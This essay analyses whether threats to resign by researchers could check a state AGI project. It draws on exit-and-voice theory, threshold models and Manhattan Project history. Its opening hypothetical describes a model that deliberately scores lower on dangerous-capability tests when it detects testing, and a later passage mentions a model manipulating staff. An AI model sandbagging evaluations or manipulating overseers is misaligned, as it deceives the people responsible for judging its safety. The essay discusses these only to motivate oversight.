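# Resignation and refusal by scientists as a check on a government AGI project

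## How a threat to resign could constrain a state project

When scientists have objected to government research programmes, a few have resigned, some have declined particular tasks, and many more have signed petitions and kept working. Researchers would face the same choices on a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. A government would run or direct such a project, with its own staff or through companies. The project's founders might give a board or an officer the legal power to stop the work, but a president might order it to continue anyway. The researchers would then be among the few people left who could slow it.

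Suppose safety staff on such a project find that a half-trained model scores lower on dangerous tasks whenever it detects signs of testing. The project's board votes to halt training, but the president, who has seen an intelligence report that China is close behind, orders it to resume. Several hundred researchers think the board was right. The board used a formal veto, a power written into law or a charter that lets a board or officer stop the work. The president's order is an override, and whatever still constrains the project afterwards is a residual check. Courts, Congress and the press can all act as residual checks, though secrecy would keep much of the story from them. The researchers can also act as one, because they already know what happened and the project needs their labour.

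### Formal vetoes and how a president gets past them

American companies still build the country's leading AI systems, but the idea of a state project has had official backing in Washington since November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, made it the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve commissioners voted for the report, which urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI. To support this, they recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and money, for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also recommended that the secretary of defense give items that AI development needs a "DX rating", the top priority grade for defence orders. Both steps would speed up the project,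 but the recommendation includes no safety board, no conditions for a pause and no officer with power to stop the work.

Congress could add all of these when it drafted a law. The comparison with the wartime bomb project also has critics. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), for example, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike the bomb project, an AGI project would probably have to absorb or direct existing companies, whose researchers already have rival employers bidding for them, and this difference matters a good deal for staff leverage.

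So far, the Trump administration has set up something much looser than a Manhattan Project. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, that the new body has no statutory authority. Without a statute, such a body has no veto that could bind the president who created it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how real vetoes might work if the US government brought AGI development under its direct control. It proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts, authorized by an act of Congress. The technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. They would do this before they start to train a model, after the first long stage of training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and each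 time someone wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers will be able to write watertight safety cases for very advanced models by the time they can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If she is right, the board would routinely clash with a president who wanted to move quickly.

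Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of a technical team, however junior, halt a training run at once by going to a single point of contact if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and its holder would stay away from the model in case it had become good at manipulating people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The staff member might have to send the compliance and risk teams a written justification within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official of the executive branch some hours later. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power under the guise of safety,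 and sketches a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

Under this design, the president could also order an immediate halt, but has no stated power to order a restart. American precedents for such a board are mostly weaker. The Interim Committee of 1945 only advised the president on atomic energy, and the four physicists on its panel were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can demand access to weapons plants and a response to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy may reject those recommendations. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the closest analogy is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

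Even on that pattern, the president would nominate the board's members. A president determined to continue could try to dismiss members who vote no, ask a friendly Congress to amend the act, or claim emergency powers that override it. He could also order the work to continue while lawyers argue over whether the order is legal. The staff-triggered pause is no more secure, because it depends on a point of contact to carry out staff requests and the president would order that person to stop, though the staff could still refuse to work.

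### Exit, voice and four ways to object

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) gave the standard names to the options these scientists have. Exit is leaving an organisation that has gone wrong, voice is objecting from inside it, and loyalty inclines people to stay and argue. Hirschman argued that exit does not always discipline the organisation. In cases such as Nigeria's railways and American public schools, he wrote, departures did little to improve the service and made voice ineffective, because the people who cared most about quality had gone. The same could happen in an AGI project. The researchers who worry most about safety have the strongest reason to leave, and those who remain will on average be readier to accept the override.

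Quiet departures also give the president no reason to change course, as when a researcher cites family reasons and takes a job elsewhere. Hirschman observed that Americans who left a place usually had no thought of improving it, and that the hippies of his day came closer to voice because they left so conspicuously. A resignation can influence policy when the person leaving gives a reason and makes a demand. It has the most influence while it is still a threat, because the government can still make concessions to prevent it.

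Hirschman, thinking of immigrants to the United States, also expected people who had gone through a lot to get in to put off admitting their doubts. Staff on a secret project go through a lot as well. They undergo months of vetting for a security clearance (the government's permission to see classified information) and may move their families to a guarded site. Some may voice their doubts late, when the project needs those staff less.

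Scientists can refuse in at least four ways, which put very different amounts of pressure on a government. One is individual resignation, such as the physicist Joseph Rotblat's from the Manhattan Project in 1944. The project loses one person's labour, but unless that person knows something nobody else does, the work continues, and the main effect is on colleagues who hear the reason. Another is collective exit, in which many staff leave, or threaten to leave, together and for the same stated reason. This can strip a project of a whole team's knowledge at once, but it is much harder to arrange.

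A scientist who refuses a particular task stays on the project and keeps a salary, access to information and a say in meetings. This suits someone who objects only to one step, such as connecting the model to military networks. The manager's obvious response is to give the task to someone else. US law protects a narrow form of this refusal. Hastings-Woodhouse cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), in which the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a job that they reasonably fear will kill or seriously injure them. She adds that a right of this kind would let contractors decline their own duties but would not stop the project.

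An official who receives a petition with no threat behind it, like the one the physicist Leo Szilard circulated in 1945, learns what the signatories think but loses nothing by ignoring them. The petition does let the signatories see how many of them there are, which can be a first step towards resigning together.

### Five conditions for leverage

Whether a threat to resign would move a president depends first on how quickly and how well the work could go on without the people who leave. A few dozen researchers may have most of the practical knowledge of how to keep a very large training run stable, and a new team would need months to acquire it. If that knowledge is in written procedures, or if AI agents can do the same work, their departure would set the project back much less.

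For the threat to be effective, the work must also be unfinished. A trained model is a set of files that people who had no part in making it can copy and run, so researchers who resign the day after training ends leave the government with a usable model. They may still have some leverage, because someone has to test the model, adapt it to new uses and build its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board vote at roughly the points where a walkout would set the government back most, since each vote comes just before a step that still needs skilled people.

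Staff who agree with each other need a way to find that out and to act at the same time. Compartmentalisation, the rule that staff learn only what their own task requires, makes this harder. A researcher in one building may not know that the board voted to stop, let alone how many people in the next building are thinking of leaving. Hastings-Woodhouse would give staff protected channels for dissent, but if each complaint goes to management separately, those channels do little to connect the people who complain.

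Scientists must also be free to leave. That depends partly on the law, since a government has ways to compel work and to punish people who talk about why they left. It also depends on their outside options, meaning what they could do and earn after leaving. A well-known researcher whom three companies want to hire risks little by threatening to resign, while someone whose whole career depends on a clearance that the government can withdraw risks far more.

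Finally, the decision-maker has to learn of the threat. In the example above, the president ordered the override, so the president must believe that people will leave. A laboratory director who fears looking weak may withhold the news or play it down. In 2004, senior officials at the US Justice Department were close to resigning before the president heard how many were ready to go.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. An irreplaceable team has no leverage if the president never hears of its threat, and even a well-organised walkout achieves little once the AI system is finished and running. This suggests that a model of the government's decision should multiply these factors rather than add them.

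### When a government would concede

A simple version compares the expected cost of refusing the staff with the cost of giving them what they want. The government concedes when

*p* × *m* × *c* > *K*

where *p* is the probability, in the president's judgement, that staff will really leave if he refuses them, *m* is the number of months of delay that their departure would cause, *c* is the cost to the government of one month's delay, and *K* is the cost of the concession. Replaceability and the stage of the work set *m*. Coordination, freedom to leave and the president's knowledge of the threat all work through *p*.

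In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the researchers demand a three-month halt while outside experts repeat the failed safety tests. The government values each month at $1 billion, so conceding would cost $3 billion. The president thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a walkout if the government refuses, and the project's managers estimate that a walkout would delay the work by eight months. The expected cost of refusing is 0.5 × 8 × $1 billion, or $4 billion, which is more than the cost of conceding, so the government concedes.

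If the managers discover that they can borrow engineers from another company, a walkout would delay the project by four months instead of eight. The expected cost of refusing then falls to $2 billion, and the government refuses, even though the researchers are as angry as before and just as likely to leave. The break-even delay in this example is six months.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* develops a similar but fuller game. Exit is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Voice is also costly, but it earns the members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. In the first version of the example, that surplus is $1 billion, the gap between what the government expects to lose from a refusal and what the concession costs. The researchers could have asked for a little more than three months and still got it. In the second version there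 is no surplus, so they would have to ask for less than two months.

A close race with China would not give the researchers more leverage, even though it makes every month more valuable. The concession they demand is itself a delay, so *c* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The president is weighing an expected loss of four months against a certain loss of three, whether a month is worth $1 billion or $50 billion. Urgency does help staff whose demand takes almost no time to grant, such as a place for an outside examiner at the safety reviews. On this model, threats to resign probably would not stop a dangerous project outright. An indefinite halt would lose more months than any walkout is likely to, so a government that wants AGI would let the staff resign.

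The model also leaves out the president's concern about precedent and the government's ability to prepare. A president may think that giving way once invites the next ultimatum, which raises *K*, perhaps far above the cost of the demand itself. A government that has warning can also lower *p* by making it more expensive to leave, or lower *m* by training understudies and making the key people write down what they know. Threatening early therefore gives the government time to prepare, but if staff wait, the AI model may already be trained.

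### Why people who agree may not act together

In the formula, *p* is a single number, but it depends on the decisions of hundreds of people who are watching one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such groups by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person starts to gain more than they lose by joining. His main example was a riot, where the danger of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover strikes as well. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because they risk more by striking when few others do.

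Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one person, even though the two crowds would ordinarily be described as the same.

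"Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same model can be applied to resignations. In a laboratory of 100 researchers, one might resign unprompted, a second after one resignation, a third after two, and so on until everyone has left. A second laboratory is identical, except that the engineer who would have resigned second has just signed a mortgage and wants to see two people go first. There, only one person resigns and the newspapers describe a lone dissenter, although 99 of the 100 researchers feel exactly as their counterparts do.

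The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has acted by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

because the people who have acted by the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the present turnout satisfies. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd that happens straight away: one per cent have acted, and only one per cent have a threshold of one per cent or less.

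Sudden jumps also occur when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds in a crowd of 100, keeping the average at 25 and varying only the spread. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, six people or fewer joined the riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone did.

A survey of staff opinion therefore gives a president little help in estimating *p*, and the staff themselves are not much better placed to estimate it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe a group whose members are all keen to act together but wait in frustration because nobody will start. The 0-to-99 crowd mobilises completely, even though its average member is far less keen. A letter that takes effect only when a set number of people have signed is one way round this problem, since nobody has to go first. Because a walkout depends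 on the people willing to move early, a government that wants to prevent one need not win over the whole staff if it can promote or transfer two or three people with low thresholds.

Close-knit teams may not walk out more easily, even though friendships can lead an individual to join. Granovetter gave the example of a person who joins once 50 per cent of a crowd has acted, and who counts each friend twice. If 48 of 100 people have acted, including 15 of his 20 friends, the turnout looks to him like 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. But when Granovetter's co-worker simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 and added friendships, the full cascade was fragile, and for most of the settings he tried the most common result was a single rioter.

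All this assumes that researchers can see who else has resigned. On a secret project they cannot, because rules meant to keep information from foreign spies would also keep news of resignations from colleagues. Granovetter calculated what happens when groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. In 37 per cent of the groups nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody acts. In another 14 per cent one person does but there is nobody who would follow, so only that person acts. If 1,000 researchers with these thresholds could all see one another, all of them would resign. If they were split into ten sealed compartments, at most one person would resign in about five of the compartments.

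## The Manhattan Project, 1943 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in 1942. Physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, and scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked out how to produce plutonium for it. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the explosive material. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the work, reported that contractors employed 120,000 people on the project at its peak.

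Early in 1943 a few physicists refused to become Army officers, and Groves gave way. At the end of 1944 one physicist left for reasons of conscience, and the work continued without him. In July 1945 about 150 scientists signed petitions about the use of the bomb against Japan, but the president never saw them. Groves needed far more from the physicists of 1943 than from the petitioners of 1945, which explains much of the difference in outcome.

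### Los Alamos without uniforms

Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to serve in uniform, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who was to direct the laboratory, at first agreed. Seidel writes in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* that when Oppenheimer began recruiting, he could not tell candidates what the work was, where they would do it or how long it would last. Many of the best nuclear physicists already had war work at Chicago, at Berkeley or at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), known as the Radiation Laboratory. By the end of January 1943, only one of the people he had asked had accepted, Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist who was working on radar at MIT.

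On 30 January Bacher and Isidor Rabi, the Radiation Laboratory's deputy director, met Oppenheimer and two Berkeley physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory. He recalled that it took some time to get an answer, and that when he and Rabi learned that scientists would take commissions in the Army, "we were horrified". They thought military control would cause friction and damage morale. Their main objection was that the whole laboratory would have to obey officers' instructions on any question, including scientific ones. Bacher and Hans Bethe, the Cornell theorist whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, had both worked with Army officers on radar and believed a military regime would be too inflexible.

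Oppenheimer took the objection to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who oversaw the science for the government. He warned him that the physicists would stick together. He said that if the Army insisted, he would lose the men from MIT, and many who had planned to join would reconsider.

Groves would not give up Army control altogether, so he and Conant wrote down a compromise in a letter of 25 February 1943, which Oppenheimer could show to the people he was trying to hire. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) divided the laboratory's work into two periods. In the first, the laboratory would do experiments in science, engineering and ordnance "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract with the University of California. In the second, which would not begin before 1 January 1944, it would carry out large-scale experiments with dangerous material, and its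 scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers. Anyone employed in the first period could decline a commission at the end of it.

The letter also split authority over the site. Oppenheimer would be responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians and their families. An Army commanding officer would be responsible for the soldiers, the housing, the guards and the fence. Both men would answer to Groves, who worked under a committee chaired by Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. The physicists had won a delay of at least ten months and the right to leave at the end of it, but no promise that the Army would drop the plan.

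Bacher accepted these terms and came to Los Alamos to run experimental physics. At the same time he handed in his resignation, to take effect on the day the Army militarised the laboratory.

Bacher's threat to resign if the Army put the scientists in uniform had several advantages. It depended on a formal change of status that everyone would notice and only the Army could order, so he would not have to decide later whether Groves had gone too far. He did not need to know how many of his colleagues agreed with him, or wait for one to go first. Groves knew from the start that if he made the change, he would lose the head of a main research division, probably with the bomb half finished. Bacher also decided before he became absorbed in the work. That absorption later kept many of his colleagues from asking whether they should still be there.

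Groves did nothing when January 1944 came. According to Seidel, he never raised the matter again, and none of the civilian scientists Oppenheimer recruited wore a uniform at Los Alamos.

Bacher's letter was probably only part of the reason the laboratory stayed under civilians. By 1944 it was working at full speed, and Groves had little reason to disturb it. The refusals of early 1943 put more pressure on him, because the project had no staff yet and could not start without one. Of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit, only 15 came. Some of the others would have come if their employers had let them go, but Rabi refused to leave the Radiation Laboratory and served only as a consultant. Radar was important war work too, so a physicist could turn Oppenheimer down without seeming unpatriotic or losing his salary.

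Groves could also easily give the physicists what they wanted, because they did not object to the bomb and a civilian laboratory would build the same weapon, perhaps sooner. He was less flexible about secrecy. When Edward Condon, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned because he disagreed with compartmentalisation, Groves kept the rule.

### How the wartime state held its staff

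The Army had a much stronger hold over younger men, because the government could draft them. Conscription had begun in 1940, and local boards decided who went. *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes folders of correspondence in which officials begged these boards to spare the project's staff. Working on a war project did not by itself exempt a man. His employer had to show that nobody else could do his job, without revealing what the project was for. One letter to an official in Missouri described a scientist as a "cyclotron engineer" on a very important project.

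A young scientist's deferment thus depended on his being hard to replace, which also meant that his resignation would have hurt the project. But the deferment rested on his job, so the young scientists the project most needed risked being drafted if they resigned.

Secrecy was one reason to keep the project's junior staff out of the Army. In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director at Chicago, pointed out that even his laboratory assistants understood what the work was for, and that the enemy might capture one if the Army sent them to the front. In October Groves issued a letter that, in Wellerstein's words, "basically authorized automatic deferments" for people on his projects. In practice, deferments were never quite automatic. The Manhattan District soon began to screen every application from its contractors, and used its influence only for those it judged justified.

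Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* reports that the Army had processed more than 60,000 deferment actions for the project by the end of the war. But in February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors, which left a large gap. A number of young civilian scientists at Los Alamos were drafted and went straight back to the laboratory as soldiers.

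They returned as members of the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army had created in May 1943 for soldiers with technical training. By 1945 it had 1,823 men at Los Alamos, most of them engineers, and 42 per cent of the laboratory's workforce was in uniform. So the Army got much of what it had originally wanted, though not among the senior staff. Men in the detachment could not bring their families to Los Alamos or the towns nearby, and for a time they had to get up at dawn for drill after working late into the night. Unlike civilians, they could not leave for another job without deserting.

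The soldiers' civilian supervisors could threaten to resign on their behalf. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of explosives, raised the soldiers' treatment with Groves during a drive to Albuquerque in 1944. Groves told him that Army matters were none of a civilian's business. "I then used my ultimate weapon: I said I would resign," Kistiakowsky recalled. Before he could, the Army replaced the detachment's commander, and the new one gave the technical divisions a say in promotions. This account relies on Kistiakowsky's memory, and the Army may have had other reasons for the change. But Groves had reason to give in, because Kistiakowsky's division was working on the hardest unsolved part of the plutonium bomb and replacing a commander was a small concession.

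Civilians at the other sites faced controls on changing jobs. According to the Manhattan District's official history of personnel, a worker who left while his employer still needed him did not receive a "certificate of availability", and without one he could not, at least technically, take another job for sixty days. If a company refused to release an expert to the project, the War Manpower Commission could also declare him available over the company's protest. The project set up offices to interview everyone who quit and persuade the good workers to return.

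These rules slowed departures but did not stop them. When DuPont, the contractor at Hanford, cut the working week to 48 hours in August 1943, steamfitters and electricians left in large numbers because their pay had fallen. Groves ordered a 54-hour week and turnover dropped. Construction workers on the project also stopped work 51 times before the end of 1946, and the District put the loss at 374,867 man-hours, or about 0.1 per cent of the potential working time. The most common cause was a dispute between unions over whose members should do a job, followed by protests against dismissals and low wages.

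Scientists also used their scarcity to get higher salaries. The District noted that many asked for more than it considered justified, and that it paid them "because the project could not succeed without their services". Army officials evidently understood how much they depended on the scientists, and would pay to keep them as long as their demands did not concern the bomb itself.

Compartmentalisation also kept the staff apart. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that the Army ordered younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes. They held seminars on the future of atomic energy anyway. John Simpson, one of these scientists, later said he had not known that senior men in the same laboratory were already discussing the same questions.

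The rule also made people less productive, which gave the project a reason to relax it. The physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young soldiers who punched numbers into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. He persuaded Oppenheimer to let him tell them. The soldiers then began to work at night and invent better methods, according to Seidel. Hilberry's letter suggests that in Chicago, at least, most of the technical staff had guessed the project's purpose long before.

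### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 with the British team. He had started work on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one, and he told himself that a British bomb would deter Hitler from using it. Later that winter, at a dinner with James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, he heard Groves remark that one purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. The Soviet army was then doing most of the fighting against Germany, and Rotblat was too shocked to answer. He also had long talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who expected an arms race after the war.

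In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1989), Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin that he finally asked to go home after Chadwick brought word from intelligence, in October 1944, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Fear of Germany had been his only reason for joining. The date surprised Sherwin, who had understood that there was no firm evidence until an American mission examined captured German papers at the end of the year, but Rotblat was certain of it.

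Chadwick warned Rotblat that leaving would cause unpleasantness with the Americans. As a member of the British team, Rotblat did not need Oppenheimer's permission, but he did need a release from Army intelligence. The security officers had followed him for months and had a thick file on him. They alleged that he planned to fly from England to Soviet-occupied Poland, parachute in and give the bomb's secrets to the Russians. Their evidence included his meetings with a young woman in Santa Fe. The agents had recorded dates and places, and Rotblat showed from diaries and witnesses that he had been elsewhere.

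Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security, accepted that the charges were false but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A writer who corresponded with Rotblat in his last years reported in The New York Review of Books that security officers threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the partly true explanation that he was worried about his wife, who had stayed in Poland and from whom he had heard nothing. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. A trunk with his notes and letters disappeared on the voyage to England in December, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* reports a suspicion that de Silva took it.

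Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, and there is no sign that his departure slowed it. His measurements of the gamma rays that atoms emit when they split were one experiment among a great many, and the laboratory tested a bomb seven months after he left.

Sherwin asked Rotblat why others had stayed, although they too had joined out of fear of Germany. Rotblat said that people react differently to the same events because many tiny influences have shaped each of them, and that in a large group somebody is bound to be at one extreme. He did not claim to be braver or more principled than the others, but he felt a special responsibility because he had helped to start the British work. Feynman explained why he himself had stayed in a BBC interview late in life, which Byers quotes. He said that in the race to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined.

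Rotblat's spectrum resembles Granovetter's range of thresholds. Rotblat was willing to resign alone, and the Army made sure that anyone who would have followed him never learned that he had resigned on principle. Three months after his resignation, in March 1945, the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from the use of the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours.

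But the ban on talking cannot be the whole explanation. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos learned that the original reason for the project was gone, and nobody resigned over it. If colleagues had known Rotblat's reason in December 1944, one or two might have followed him, but a large walkout seems very unlikely.

### The Franck Report and the petition

The scientists at Chicago had more time to think because they had largely solved their main problems while those at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the bombs. They began to discuss what atomic weapons would do to the world after the war. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, the president's advisers on atomic energy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, led a committee of seven, including Leo Szilard, that wrote a reply in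 ten days.

The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 argued mainly from American interests. It warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years, each light enough to carry by air and able to destroy more than ten square miles of a city. The United States would be especially exposed because its people and industry were crowded into a few large urban areas, so it needed an international agreement to control these weapons. A surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries distrust the United States. The report therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world over an uninhabited area.

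Franck took the report to Washington himself. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives an early attack might save. Four days later Compton and three other senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, told the Interim Committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Historians are unsure whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, its main author, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

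Szilard next tried to reach President Truman directly. He had helped start the project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In his petition of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use them in that phase of the war. He collected 59 signatures in Chicago and then rewrote the text to attract more.

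The version of 17 July, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, was milder because it did not rule out an atomic attack. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Softening the demand gained Szilard eleven more signatures, for a total of seventy including his own.

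Copies of the petition went to the other sites. At Oak Ridge, 67 people signed a version that asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it, but the military then stopped the petition from circulating. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller planned to circulate his copy. Teller later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of it on the ground that scientists had no business meddling in politics. So the petition never circulated among the people assembling the weapon. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, counted about 152 signatures on the various versions in the National Archives.

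### Compton's poll

In the same month Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to find out what the scientists thought. Section chiefs showed each participant five options, and the participant put the number of one in an envelope. The 150 people who took part were about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) gives the following counts.

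| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring Japan's surrender soonest, at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
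| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The surviving text of the report dates the poll to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the bomb's first test on 16 July, which would fit Thursday 12 July.

Both sides could find support in the results. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, added the first two rows and concluded that 61 per cent wanted to use the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 a magazine added the second and third rows instead and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first. Both totals included the second option, a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a blast over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. The 69 people who voted for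 it may not have agreed about which they meant.

The poll shows that the Chicago scientists were far from agreeing on a common demand. Only 19 of the 150 wanted to keep the bomb out of military use for the rest of the war, which was roughly what Szilard had asked for in his first draft. Most of the others would have accepted an attack if a warning failed. Anyone trying to organise a walkout would have had trouble stating its purpose.

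### How the petition ended up in a file

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and he handed it to Compton on 19 July. According to Gest, Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July with a covering letter. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put the papers in a secret file.

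Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to the president. He thought that letting the scientists express their views by petition would make it easier to control those with political ideas and keep them in "proper channels". Stimson's office did not follow his advice. According to a War Department memorandum written the following year, it saw no point in troubling the White House, because the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb and the scientists had given their views through Compton's panel.

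While the signatures were still coming in, Groves was looking for a way to punish Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him when they met in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had given away secrets, Groves could have had him charged under the Espionage Act. Cherwell's reply didn't help Groves. He recalled that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had refused to answer a technical question because he now worked for the American government. The exchange survives in Groves and Lindemann (1945), *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Lindemann was Cherwell's family name).

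The pressure continued after Japan surrendered. Nichols wrote to remind Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, Groves had it classified as secret. The officer who wrote to explain the classification supposed that the petition might lead readers to conclude there had been "some dissension in the project", which might have slowed the work. The government did not release the text until 1958.

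Two lists in the same file sort the Chicago signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few of the signatories kept working on weapons. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted to.

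### Whether the petition shows that scientists had no leverage

The historian Barton Bernstein wrote that the petition could not halt the project's momentum, and Gest agreed that by 1945 the momentum was too great. They are probably right about July 1945. But the petition's failure is much weaker evidence about what scientists might have achieved by threatening to stop work, because nobody made that threat.

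In the letter he sent round with the first draft of his petition, Szilard admitted that the chance of changing the president's mind might be small (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wanted a large number of scientists to go on record against the bomb on moral grounds. He compared their position with that of Germans who had kept silent under the Nazis, and added that Americans could speak up without risking life or liberty. He did not suggest that anyone should stop work if Truman refused. Cherwell told Groves, however, that in Oxford before the war Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to help with any lethal use of nuclear chain reactions.

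A threat to resign would also have come too late. The final petition is dated 17 July, the day after Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. If all 70 people who signed in Chicago had quit that day, the Army would still have had its bombs in August. Chicago had done its part of the work long before. In the autumn of 1944, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Conant had already moved as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare to Los Alamos. The signers' job titles also suggest that the project could have continued without them. Szilard and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner signed, but 20 of the 70 were research assistants or junior chemists and physicists, and about a dozen worked in biology or health. Two were soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment, who could not have resigned.

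Staff at Los Alamos had much more leverage a year earlier, in the middle of 1944. They still did not know how to make the plutonium bomb work, and nobody elsewhere could have taken over quickly. A dozen resignations in the right groups might have delayed Groves by months. But the people there were caught up in the work, and apart from Rotblat they showed little wish to stop. A sizeable group of scientists did later want to restrain the government, but they were in Chicago, and the project no longer needed them much.

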